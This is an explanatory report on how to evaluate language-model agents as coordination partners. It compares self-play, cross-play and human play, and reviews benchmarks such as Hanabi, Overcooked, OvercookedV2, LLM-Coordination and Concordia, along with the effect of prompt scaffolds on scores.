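# Evaluating how language-model agents coordinate with human partners

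## Why a good score with copies does not show a good partner

A language-model agent is a large language model with software that lets it act, such as by making moves in a game, editing files or steering a robot. Such agents increasingly work alongside people and other developers' agents. To find out how good a partner an agent makes, a developer has to measure what a team achieves with the agent in it, and must choose the agent's teammates. Copies of the same agent are the easiest choice, but a team of copies can earn a nearly perfect score even though the agent fails with the first unfamiliar partner. Researchers knew this problem from game-playing agents well before language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

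### Teams, policies and scores

The usual mathematical model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, every agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the task's state, and picks an action. The actions together change the state and produce one reward that all the agents share, so no agent can gain at a partner's expense. Since the information is partial, one agent often knows something that another needs and has to convey it by whatever means the task allows.

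A policy is an agent's complete rule for acting: given everything the agent has observed and done so far, it fixes the next action, or the probability of each possible action. For a policy π₁ in the first seat and a policy π₂ in the second, the expected score is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the shared reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance events in the task and the policies. When γ is 1, J is the pair's average total score.

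J belongs to a pair, so no policy has a J of its own. Tests of coordination differ in where the partner comes from:

- In self-play, a copy of the same agent takes every seat.
- In cross-play, the team consists of agents that were developed or generated independently.
- In human play, at least one of the agent's partners is a real person.

The seats are rarely alike. One player moves first, or stands nearer the stove, or holds the information that the other lacks. A cross-play score therefore averages over both seatings. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define it for agents i and j as

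XP(i, j) = ½ E[J(πᵢ in seat 1, πⱼ in seat 2) + J(πⱼ in seat 1, πᵢ in seat 2)]

The outer average is there because an agent may produce a different policy each time somebody runs it.

The difference between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores is the usual measure of how heavily it depends on its copies. This difference needs careful interpretation because it can have more than one cause. Two agents may have clashing conventions, which are shared rules for acting or reading a signal that work only if both partners follow the same one. But Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, point out that a partner who moves along a slightly different path can also put the agent in a situation it never encountered in training, and the agent then breaks down without any disagreement about strategy.

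### Why copies are enough in chess

Self-play became known for its success in competitive games. Programs for chess, Go and poker became superhuman largely by playing against themselves, and then beat people they had never played before. This was possible because of a property of two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is already the most damaging reply to the agent's, so the agent does at least as well against any other strategy. There may be several equilibria, but as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge*, they are interchangeable: each player can take their strategy from a different one and lose nothing. So a program that finds any equilibrium of a zero-sum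 game by playing itself is guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff against opponents it has never played.

The guarantee does not hold when the agents share a reward. Even if the pair (π₁, π₂) achieves the highest possible J, that does not set a lower bound on J(π₁, π₃) for some other partner π₃. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects a payoff of 3, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to pick the best option, worth 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

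Two agents can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road and each must pick a side. They score 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise, so both left and both right are optimal. If agent A always keeps left and agent B always keeps right, each scores 1 in self-play. In cross-play they score ½(0 + 0) = 0, even though each plays its half of an optimal solution.

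A third agent, C, chooses a side by tossing a coin. It scores only ½ in self-play, far below A. But with a stranger who is equally likely to keep left or right, A and C both have an expected score of ½, so A's advantage in self-play does not carry over. If the strangers are all British drivers, who keep left, A always scores 1 and B always scores 0, even though A and B have the same self-play score.

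Many more such clashes are possible when players have partial information, because they need a shared meaning for every signal. In Hayler and colleagues' version of the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which one it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.) The light can mean cat or dog, and either convention earns 10 every time if both players use it. With a stranger who is equally likely to hold either convention, signalling is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 on average, while removing the wall is worth 5 with any partner who guesses what they see. Tuning an agent for self-play still favours the light, because copies that share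 a convention earn 10 with it instead of 5.

### What strangers may have agreed on

Two research traditions deal with unfamiliar partners, and they make different assumptions about what the partners have in common.

Zero-shot coordination is the narrower problem. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several designers whose agents must work together on tasks that have not yet been specified, and ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" A learning rule is a general procedure for producing a policy for any task. The designers may agree on this rule but not on a strategy for a particular game, and their agents have no time to adjust to each other once play begins.

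Hu and colleagues give the example of two strangers who each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can't do better than chance, which gives an average score of 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9, it becomes the sensible choice because it is the only one that stands out. Two agents who both reason this way score 0.9, while picking at random among the other nine gives about 0.11. An agent that maximises its self-play score will never choose the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which trains an agent with a partner for whom the labels on interchangeable parts of the game (the levers, or the colours of cards) are shuffled, so that arbitrary conventions no longer raise the score.

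Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem and a more demanding one. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, start with the example of a cyclist who falls in a park in a foreign country. Passers-by rush to help, all with the same aim, without knowing who has a phone, who knows first aid or who speaks which language. They also describe a pick-up football match, where a good player works out within minutes whether to run the midfield or stay out of the way. In ad hoc teamwork, the partners can be of any origin, and the newcomer is supposed to assess them and adapt.

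Stone and colleagues also propose a test. The evaluator draws a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, replaces a random member with the first candidate agent and records the score. The evaluator then does the same with the second candidate, and repeats the process over many teams and tasks. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool, but a different pool can reverse the ranking.

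Researchers do not fully agree on how zero-shot coordination differs from ad hoc teamwork. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and a common objective, though teammates may also have their own aims. They treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent has the same reward. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also treats ad hoc teamwork as the broader setting. Hu and colleagues focus instead on whether there is time to learn about the partner and whether the partner was also built to work with strangers. The most useful distinction for tests with people comes from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* by Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025). In zero-shot coordination, the partners come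 from the same training algorithm, while in ad hoc teamwork they may come from any algorithm or be human.

Playing with people is a form of ad hoc teamwork because people have not agreed in advance to follow any learning rule. Cross-play between agents trained separately with the same method is still useful as a quick screen. Hu and colleagues argue that if these agents cannot work together, they are unlikely to succeed with people. Success in cross-play does not show that they will succeed with people, because the agents can share a convention that no person would think of.

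### Text agents, code agents and scaffolds

With language models, it is less obvious what counts as a copy. A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model, turns it into an agent. Hayler and colleagues distinguish two common designs.

For every move, a text agent's scaffold gives the model a description of the game, the agent's role and the history so far, and the model returns an action. In self-play, two instances of one model play different roles with the same prompt. Each instance reasons only about its own role, and neither has written a plan for the other, so even two copies can form incompatible plans.

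In a code agent, the model writes a program that plays the game. The program covers every seat, so in self-play the parts that control each seat were written to work together. If the same model writes a second program from the same prompt, that program may use different conventions, and pairing the two is already cross-play. A developer who reports that a model "coordinates with itself" therefore has to say whether one program played both seats or two separately written programs played together. Code agents take less compute to run over many games, and a researcher can read the policy. A text agent's policy is only implicit, so the researcher has to estimate it by asking for the same move many times.

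*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the ad hoc teamwork problem to language models. These models can try to resolve their differences in ordinary language without an agreed protocol, which is one reason to hope they will do better with strangers than older agents did. But a test with copies can be misleading if the scaffold's prompt explains how to read a particular hint, because both copies then receive a convention from the developer that a stranger does not. Hayler and colleagues criticise much earlier work for relying on specialised scaffolds that independent developers would be unlikely to share.

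### Hanabi and Overcooked

Two games supply much of the evidence on coordination with strangers.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who win or lose together. Bard and colleagues set out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each (four in games of four or five players) and see everybody's hand except their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

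- Give a hint, by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card and draw a new one, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour's stack, it stays there, and a completed stack returns a token. If not, the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives.

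The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. Each card in the stacks is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its last life gets zero (strict scoring), but many researchers let it keep the points made so far (partial scoring).

The team has too few tokens to name the colour and rank of every card it has to play, so good teams read more into a hint than its literal content. A player who hears "this card is red" while the red stack is empty may conclude that the card is a red 1, because the hint would otherwise be of little use. People make inferences like this in their first game. Agents trained by self-play also develop hidden meanings, but theirs are harder to guess. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card",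 while its partner, from a separate training run of the same method, took the hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained with that method averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

Overcooked tests coordination of movement and division of labour. Carroll and colleagues built it as a simplified version of a video game about a restaurant kitchen. Two cooks move on a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook has six actions: four directions, waiting, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what the cook is facing. A round in their experiments lasts 400 steps. The five standard kitchens, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still uses, pose different problems:

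- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter way to different stations, so each should take the jobs that suit their side.
- Coordination Ring has a narrow circular path on which the two must agree on how to get round.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, and neither can make a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

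Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so unlike in Hanabi, the only thing they can't see is what their partner will do next. Carroll and colleagues describe a situation where a soup is ready and the best plan is for the human to fetch an onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the human is clearly heading for a plate. An agent that assumes its partner will act optimally also goes for a plate, and one of the two trips is wasted.

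### Three questions to keep apart

An evaluator who wants a good partner for people needs to know whether the agent can do the task, whether it can coordinate with agents that the same method or model produced separately, and whether it can coordinate with people. A high self-play score is good evidence that the agent can do the task, but a low one is ambiguous, because copies of a text agent may clash. Testing coordination with separately produced agents requires cross-play, and only human play directly tests coordination with people. Scores on these tests can differ widely. One Hanabi agent that Hu and colleagues tested averaged 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, but 9.15 with members of a board game club, under partial scoring. Weak human play cannot account for the whole drop, because the same group averaged 15.75 with an other-play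 agent on the same decks.

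## Choosing a task that requires a partner

A team's score is evidence of coordination only if the team had to coordinate to earn it. Two cooks who each make soup at their own end of a kitchen can serve plenty while ignoring each other, so a test in that kitchen mostly ranks agents by how well they cook. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the task requires coordination before choosing partners.

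### What the task must contain

Four properties matter, and a task can lack any of them:

- Work that one player cannot finish alone. Otherwise a strong agent can carry a weak partner, or shut them out, and the score hardly changes.
- Hidden information that is worth communicating. One player has to know something that changes what the other should do, and passing it on must earn more than it costs.
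- More than one workable division of labour. If there is only one good way to play, agents find it separately and have nothing to agree on.
- Room to adapt. A player needs enough time and feedback to notice what the partner is doing and change course.

A task with only some of these properties can still be useful, as long as nobody treats its score as evidence about the ones it lacks. The first property is the easiest to check. Evaluators can replace the partner with one who stands still and see how much of the score remains.

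Hiding information from agents does not always make a task harder for them. Gessler and colleagues point out, following earlier work on a StarCraft benchmark, that if a task always starts in the same state and involves no chance, there is an optimal plan in which each agent only has to count time steps. Two copies of an agent could memorise their moves and succeed no matter what the designer hides from them. The hidden information must also be impossible to infer. For example, a cook who can't see into the pot still knows what it holds if they have watched every onion go in.

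A seemingly minor change in settings can leave players little room to adapt to each other. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, shortens Overcooked rounds from the 400 steps used by Carroll and colleagues to 50, and cuts the cooking time from 20 steps to 5. Players can still make soup, but a player who misjudges their partner has little time to recover.

### Which Overcooked kitchens need two cooks

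Of the five standard kitchens, only Forced Coordination requires the cooks to pass items to each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, a divider also separates them, but each side has everything needed to make soup, so either cook can complete orders alone. A single cook could also complete orders in any of the other three, though more slowly.

Agents trained by self-play do badly with unfamiliar partners in some of these kitchens, and researchers had taken this as a sign that the kitchens test coordination. Gessler and colleagues doubted this. They first built the Button Game, a variant of the Cat & Dog game that requires no convention. Alice sees the animal and presses any one of N buttons. Each button controls two lamps, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which lamp is lit, so he can always guess the animal correctly, whichever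 button Alice presses. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and then mixed the partners, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had learned only the lamps that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

They then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play from unusual starting points. To get these starting points, they let the second group's agents play each other, saved every tenth state and began later training rounds from states in that collection. They repeated this ten times during training. No agent ever trained with another agent, so no pair could develop a shared convention. The average scores were:

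| Kitchen | Can one cook make a soup alone? | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Varied starting states: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Yes | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Yes | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | No | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Yes | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

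There was no gap in the first two kitchens. Forced Coordination had a gap, but familiarity with more states removed nearly all of it. A task can therefore require a partner and still leave the two players almost nothing to agree on.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where agents still scored 71 and 44 points lower with other partners than with copies of themselves. Part of the gap in Coordination Ring arose because some agents found a faster way to play with their copies, which raised the self-play average. But the agents had practised from states that their later partners had helped to produce, so those partners were more familiar than strangers would be.

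The original kitchens are still useful for tests with people. When Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, the agents stalled when a human left plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room. They stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. That is a serious fault in a partner, whatever its cause, but an agent without it may still be unable to settle on a convention with a stranger or tell that person something they don't know.

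### Recipes that only one cook can see

OvercookedV2, the replacement that Gessler and colleagues built, adds the missing hidden information and chance. Each cook sees only the squares nearby. The game draws a recipe at random and shows it on an indicator that one cook may be unable to see. A wrong delivery can cost as much as a correct one earns. Starting positions can vary too. The new kitchens fall into three classes:

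- In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the recipe and the other cooks. The first can put an ingredient on a counter as a signal, which works only if the other reads it correctly, or pay to press a button that displays the recipe.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. They have to work out a code during the game, and no fixed policy is enough.
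- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback. A cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to understand the gesture.

In the simpler Grounded Coordination kitchen, agents trained by self-play averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with new partners. Varying the starting states in training raised the average with new partners only to −17. Other-play reached 4, and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier versions of them, did best with 46. In the two kitchens where the cooks must form a code, no method averaged more than 23 with new partners, although self-play scores went up to 194.

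Unfamiliar states explain some, but not most, of these failures. In the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, varying the starting states raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. An evaluator who uses OvercookedV2 should therefore report each kitchen separately, because an average would mix communication failures with failures caused by unfamiliar states.

### What early language models could do

All the agents in these experiments learned by trial and error in a particular kitchen. A general language model has had no such practice, so it has no habitual route for a partner to disrupt. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such models coordinate without training in the game. The models tested, including GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still instructive.

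The benchmark has two parts. In the first, text agents play four cooperative games: Hanabi, Overcooked, Collab Capture and Collab Escape. The last two are chases through a maze of rooms. In Collab Capture, two agents corner a thief, and one may have to open or close a door instead of joining the pursuit. In Collab Escape, they repair two generators while a killer hunts them. The team wins if either agent gets out, so one may have to act as bait.

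The second part has 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 situations from these games. Each situation has one question about the state of the game, one about the partner's intentions or needs, and one about the best next move. Agashe and colleagues wrote the questions by hand and removed any that lacked a clear best answer.

GPT-4-turbo did well where the state of the kitchen determines what to do. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored 260 in Asymmetric Advantages, 180 in Forced Coordination and 160 in Counter Circuit, more than the baseline self-play agents from 2019. In their own implementation of these kitchens, Gessler and colleagues later trained self-play agents that averaged 278, 199 and 163. In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 points, while trained agents reached about 24. Similarly, it correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game, but under 40%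 of those about the best joint move.

Agashe and colleagues also describe language models as robust to unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo averaged 15.0 points with a trained agent that gives literal hints, compared with 13.7 with a copy of itself. However, each pairing played only three games, and the Overcooked results with a program that imitates human players come from a single game in each seat. In Forced Coordination, an Overcooked layout where neither cook can work alone, GPT-4-turbo scored 120 with this program from one seat and 80 from the other, well below its 180 with a copy. The program was a weak cook, so the drop may reflect its poor play, its unfamiliarity to the model, or both.

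The chase games show why a simple baseline is useful. A greedy strategy caught the thief in half of the Collab Capture trials but never escaped the killer in Collab Escape. An agent can therefore succeed half the time in Collab Capture with little thought for its partner, so Collab Escape is the more demanding test.

### Partners with interests of their own

In all these games, the players share one score. Outside games, a partner often wants something slightly different. For example, a colleague may want the project to succeed but also want to go home early. The Concordia contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference tested language agents in mixed-motive situations, where interests partly overlap and partly conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

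The characters in Concordia talk and act in ordinary language. A program called the Game Master decides what follows from their actions and computes the scores. There were five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose a pub, each with a favourite, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but those who keep working still earn theirs in the meantime.
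- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own people satisfied.
- Contestants on a reality show play classic dilemmas, with time to talk before they choose.

Each test mixes copies of the agent being tested with background characters, such as naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperate only if others do. In resident mode the copies form the majority. In visitor mode a single agent joins a group of strangers and has to learn its conventions, which is close to the ad hoc teamwork problem. Some final tests included characters with whom cooperation brought no benefit, so an agent that cooperated with everyone would do badly.

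Twenty-five teams entered agents, all built on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams supplied only the scaffold, so nobody could win by paying for a better model. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ran the final tests on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest theoretically possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline.

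The average is hard to interpret on its own, because a stubborn partner may make the theoretical maximum unattainable. The results also come from one small model from 2024, which sometimes produced meaningless output. The use of held-out scenarios is of more lasting value, because several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than in the final tests. Smith and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds may have overfitted, meaning that they suited the public scenarios and little else.

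### Kitchens that no agent can learn by heart

Fourteen new scenarios are enough to reveal overfitting, but not to prevent it. An alternative is to let a program generate so many tasks that memorising them is pointless. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did this for Overcooked. Their generator works as follows:

1. Pick one of the five standard kitchens and remove everything except the walls.
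2. Put an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving station at reachable points along the walls, then add extra ones at random.
3. Place the cooks. If a divider splits the kitchen, put one on each side.
4. Turn half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and pad them all to the same size.
5. Discard any kitchen whose stations are in the same places as in a kitchen reserved for testing.

The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play across these kitchens, then tested them with separately trained partners in the five original kitchens and 100 new ones. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing in the 100 new ones, even if they had trained with varied partners. Agents trained across kitchens could work in new kitchens and with new partners. Further training in one kitchen improved their performance there but made it worse elsewhere.

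The generator guarantees that a kitchen can be solved, but not that solving it takes two cooks. In the three undivided designs, one cook can often reach everything. The new kitchens also reuse the walls of the old ones, so an agent sees a new arrangement in a familiar room. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) likewise used 6,000 generated kitchens, with a path-finding program to check that the cooks could get to the stations. The paper notes that the easier of its five test kitchens let the cooks work independently in separate areas. Anyone who generates tasks for a coordination test should filter out those that don't require a partner, for instance by discarding kitchens where a lone cook does nearly as well as two.

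Jha and colleagues also ran a study with 80 people, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Each person played several rounds of 200 steps with different agents in random order and rated each agent afterwards. Teams with E3T, an agent trained in the same kitchen with a partner that sometimes moves at random, scored highest. Teams with the agents trained across kitchens scored almost as high, although these agents had never practised in that kitchen, and clearly outscored teams with fictitious co-play. People also rated these agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with than E3T, and these agents bumped into their human partners least often.

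Jha and colleagues think the two results are connected, because an agent that makes way for people and follows their lead earns less when they play badly. The agent that knew the kitchen best would have come out ahead on score alone. Generated kitchens offer a similar safeguard for a code agent, because the model has to write a program that works in kitchens it has not seen.

### Minimal games and rich tasks

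A minimal game contains little besides one difficulty, so a failure has few possible explanations. In the Button Game, the only thing that can go wrong is that Bob does not recognise a lamp. Jha and colleagues used a similarly simple game, Dual Destination, in which two players on a small grid earn points while they stand on different green squares and lose a small amount for every step. Few rich tasks have a known best score, but here they could calculate that a perfect partner would score 0.955 on their scale and compare their agents' average of 0.931 with it.

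But a result from a minimal task may not hold when the task becomes even slightly more complex. When Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares as a second way to earn the reward, the same method scored 0.404. It still beat the other methods, but the first version alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

Rich tasks look more like real work, but they make it harder to tell why an agent failed. To address this, the Concordia organisers labelled each situation in advance with the skills it seemed to require. They estimated that situations calling for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. However, only the pub situation was labelled for coordination, and it was also the only one labelled for hidden information and social networks. With only five kinds of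 situation, the analysis can't separate a weakness in coordination from whatever else makes choosing a pub difficult.

LLM-Coordination also uses questions to find out why a model fails, such as whether it misread the kitchen or its partner. Agashe and colleagues report that performance on the questions correlates with success in the games, but they compared only four models, too few to establish which skill matters in which game.

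It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of task, with the minimal game as a simplified part of the rich one. The Grounded Coordination kitchens do roughly this by placing the signalling problem from Cat & Dog inside a working kitchen. If an agent handles the minimal game but fails in the kitchen, the evaluator can look for the cause in planning or movement.

### Strategies that the model has already read

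A language model may have read much of what people have written about Hanabi and Overcooked in strategy guides, research papers and public code. This makes it difficult to tell whether the model worked out what a hint meant or remembered it, a problem that mattered less for agents trained from scratch. Well-studied games also have clear measures and results to compare against, which is partly why Agashe and colleagues chose theirs.

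Unlike a leaked exam paper, a remembered convention can be a real advantage. If the agent's future partners are experienced Hanabi players who know the same guides, it will play better with them. That doesn't show it will do as well with beginners, or in a workplace task that has no guide. Remembered conventions also inflate cross-play scores between language models, since models from different companies may have been trained on the same pages.

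Conventions can also come from the prompt. The Overcooked prompt in LLM-Coordination told the model that it and its partner had agreed on certain conventions, and listed them.

Changing surface details gives only limited protection against memorisation. An agent can't reuse a memorised route in a newly generated kitchen, but it can still follow the familiar advice to pass onions across the counter. Scenarios in the Concordia contest differed in time, place and number of players, but the haggling scenarios still tested haggling. A stricter test changes the rules so that a well-known convention becomes useless or harmful, and compares the agent's score with its score in the standard game. Since the new rules may be harder, the evaluator also needs a comparison group, such as people who have never played either version. If the agent's score drops much more than theirs, memory probably accounted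 for part of its original score.

### The benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Partner | Channel of communication | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvercookedV2, by Gessler and colleagues | Separately trained agents | Movement, items on counters; in some kitchens a costly button or delivery feedback | Correct deliveries, minus wrong ones and button costs |
| LLM-Coordination games, by Agashe and colleagues | Copies; also an imitation of human players in Overcooked and trained agents in Hanabi | Visible actions; hints in Hanabi | Points, or the rate of captures and escapes and the turns needed |
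| LLM-Coordination questions, by Agashe and colleagues | None; the text describes one | None | Correct answers |
| Concordia contest, by Smith and colleagues | Background characters and other contestants' agents | Conversation in ordinary language | The agent's own result, rescaled from 0 to 1, and its ranking |
| Cross-environment Cooperation, by Jha and colleagues | Separately trained agents and 80 people | Movement and items on counters | Deliveries; with people, also ratings and collisions |
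| Dual Destination, by Jha and colleagues | Separately trained agents | Movement | Time on the right squares, minus step costs |

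## Fixing the prompts, the timing and the scoring rules

After choosing a task, an evaluator must decide what the agent reads before each move, how long it may think and how to score a lost game. These decisions can change a score by several points even if the model, the game and the partner stay the same.

Published Hanabi scores differ widely for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In SPIN-Bench (Yao and colleagues, 2025), it scored 6 out of 25 in the two-player game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.2 for the same model with a simple prompt. The scoring rule can't explain the difference, because both benchmarks let a team that loses its last life keep its points. But Yao and colleagues don't state how many games they ran or which shuffles of the deck they used, so readers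 can't tell how much of the gap comes from the prompt rather than chance.

### The same models with three scaffolds

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models in teams of two, three, four and five, with a separate copy of the same model in every seat. Each team size played ten games. The ten shuffles were the same for all models, so no model could do better by drawing easier cards. Most of the models date from 2025 and a few from 2024, so the scores are no guide to what current models can do. The comparison between scaffolds is more useful. There were three, with names from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

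- Watson supplies the minimum. Before each move, the model reads the state of the game, the other players' cards and what the hints have directly told each player about their own hand.
- Sherlock adds the deductions that follow from the hints. If a player holds a yellow 5 and a red 1 and hears "red", the prompt lists the second card as red and also rules out red for the first. It contains strategy advice too, and tells the model to work out probabilities before it moves.
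- Mycroft supplies no deductions. The model keeps its own notes on what every player knows. At its next turn it reads these notes again, together with its previous move and the reasons for it.

With the Watson prompt, reasoning models generally scored above 13 points and the others below 10. The Sherlock prompt helped the reasoning models on average, with Gemini 2.5 Flash gaining 4.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.9 and o4-mini only 0.6. It lowered the scores of all the other models except Mistral Medium 3, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 4.1 points and Grok-3 by 3.9. Ramesh and colleagues found that these models could follow a simple instruction such as "always play the safe move", but often became confused when they also had to calculate probabilities. Many of them ran out of lives earlier in the game. A prompt that helps one model can therefore handicap another, so giving every model the same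 prompt does not make a comparison neutral.

Only the four best reasoning models played with Mycroft. Compared with Sherlock, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1 and o3 1.2. The effect on a comparison between two models can be large:

| Average over all team sizes | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | about 14.4 | about 17.0 | 14.9 |
| o4-mini | about 14.4 | about 15.0 | 11.3 |

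Ramesh and colleagues report the Mycroft averages, and the other figures are calculated from the changes they give. The two models look equally good with the minimal prompt, but their scores are 3.6 points apart when they have to keep their own notes. Poor notes probably explain part of this gap. When o4-mini graded the notes from five-player games against the true deductions, it gave Grok-3-mini's notes 0.57 out of 1 for accuracy and its own 0.33. These grades are only a rough guide because o4-mini was one of the models being graded.

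Sherlock differs from Watson in several ways, so the totals don't show which change helped. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play a single five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with Watson, 14.5 with the SPIN-Bench prompt, 15.4 with the SPIN-Bench prompt minus its deductions, and 16.1 with Sherlock. Without one very low score, the Watson average would have been 13.2. Removing the deductions, which were correct, seems to have raised the score, but ten runs of one deal are too few to be sure. This deal was one of the ten in the main test, where Grok-3-mini went on to get the best scores with Sherlock in teams of three and four. The choice of prompt may have favoured that model. An evaluator can avoid this doubt by comparing prompts on separate deals and with more than one model.

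The number of candidate moves a model writes before choosing one can also affect its score. When Grok-3-mini wrote five and then picked one, its Watson score rose by about 1.5 points in teams of three to five, but its Sherlock score hardly changed.

The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. Mycroft is closer to play at a table, where people have to remember the hints, and to long tasks with people, where an agent usually has to remember things too. But an agent that fails with Mycroft may have forgotten a hint or misunderstood its partner, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which. Running the same games with supplied deductions removes most of the memory problem, so having both scores is more informative than having either one. Ramesh and colleagues used only Mycroft when they mixed two models in one team, so that result may not hold for the other scaffolds.

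### Scores in larger teams

Scores tended to fall as teams grew, although DeepSeek-R1 with Watson and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Sherlock were slight exceptions. With Mycroft, all the models except o3 scored lower in pairs than in teams of three or four. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this largely to errors in the notes. The ranking of the models also changed with team size. With Watson, o3 came first in teams of two, three and four, but in teams of five it was 0.9 points behind DeepSeek-R1. With Sherlock, o3 led in pairs, and Grok-3-mini led in teams of three (18.0) and four (17.4).

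Adding players also changes the game somewhat. Two players hold five cards each and leave 40 in the deck, while five players hold four each and leave 30. In a larger team, each player gets fewer turns, and two teammates can combine their hints, one naming a card's colour and the other its rank. A change in score therefore reflects the smaller hands and shorter deck as well as the difficulty of coordinating with more partners.

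Ramesh and colleagues argue that language models may handle different team sizes better than agents trained for Hanabi, whose scores fell from over 20 in pairs to about 15 in teams of five. The comparison is uneven because the trained agents played with unfamiliar partners, while the language models played with copies of themselves. Ramesh and colleagues also cite a trained agent whose self-play scores fell much less, from at least 20 in teams of two to four to about 18 in teams of five.

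### What a lost game is worth

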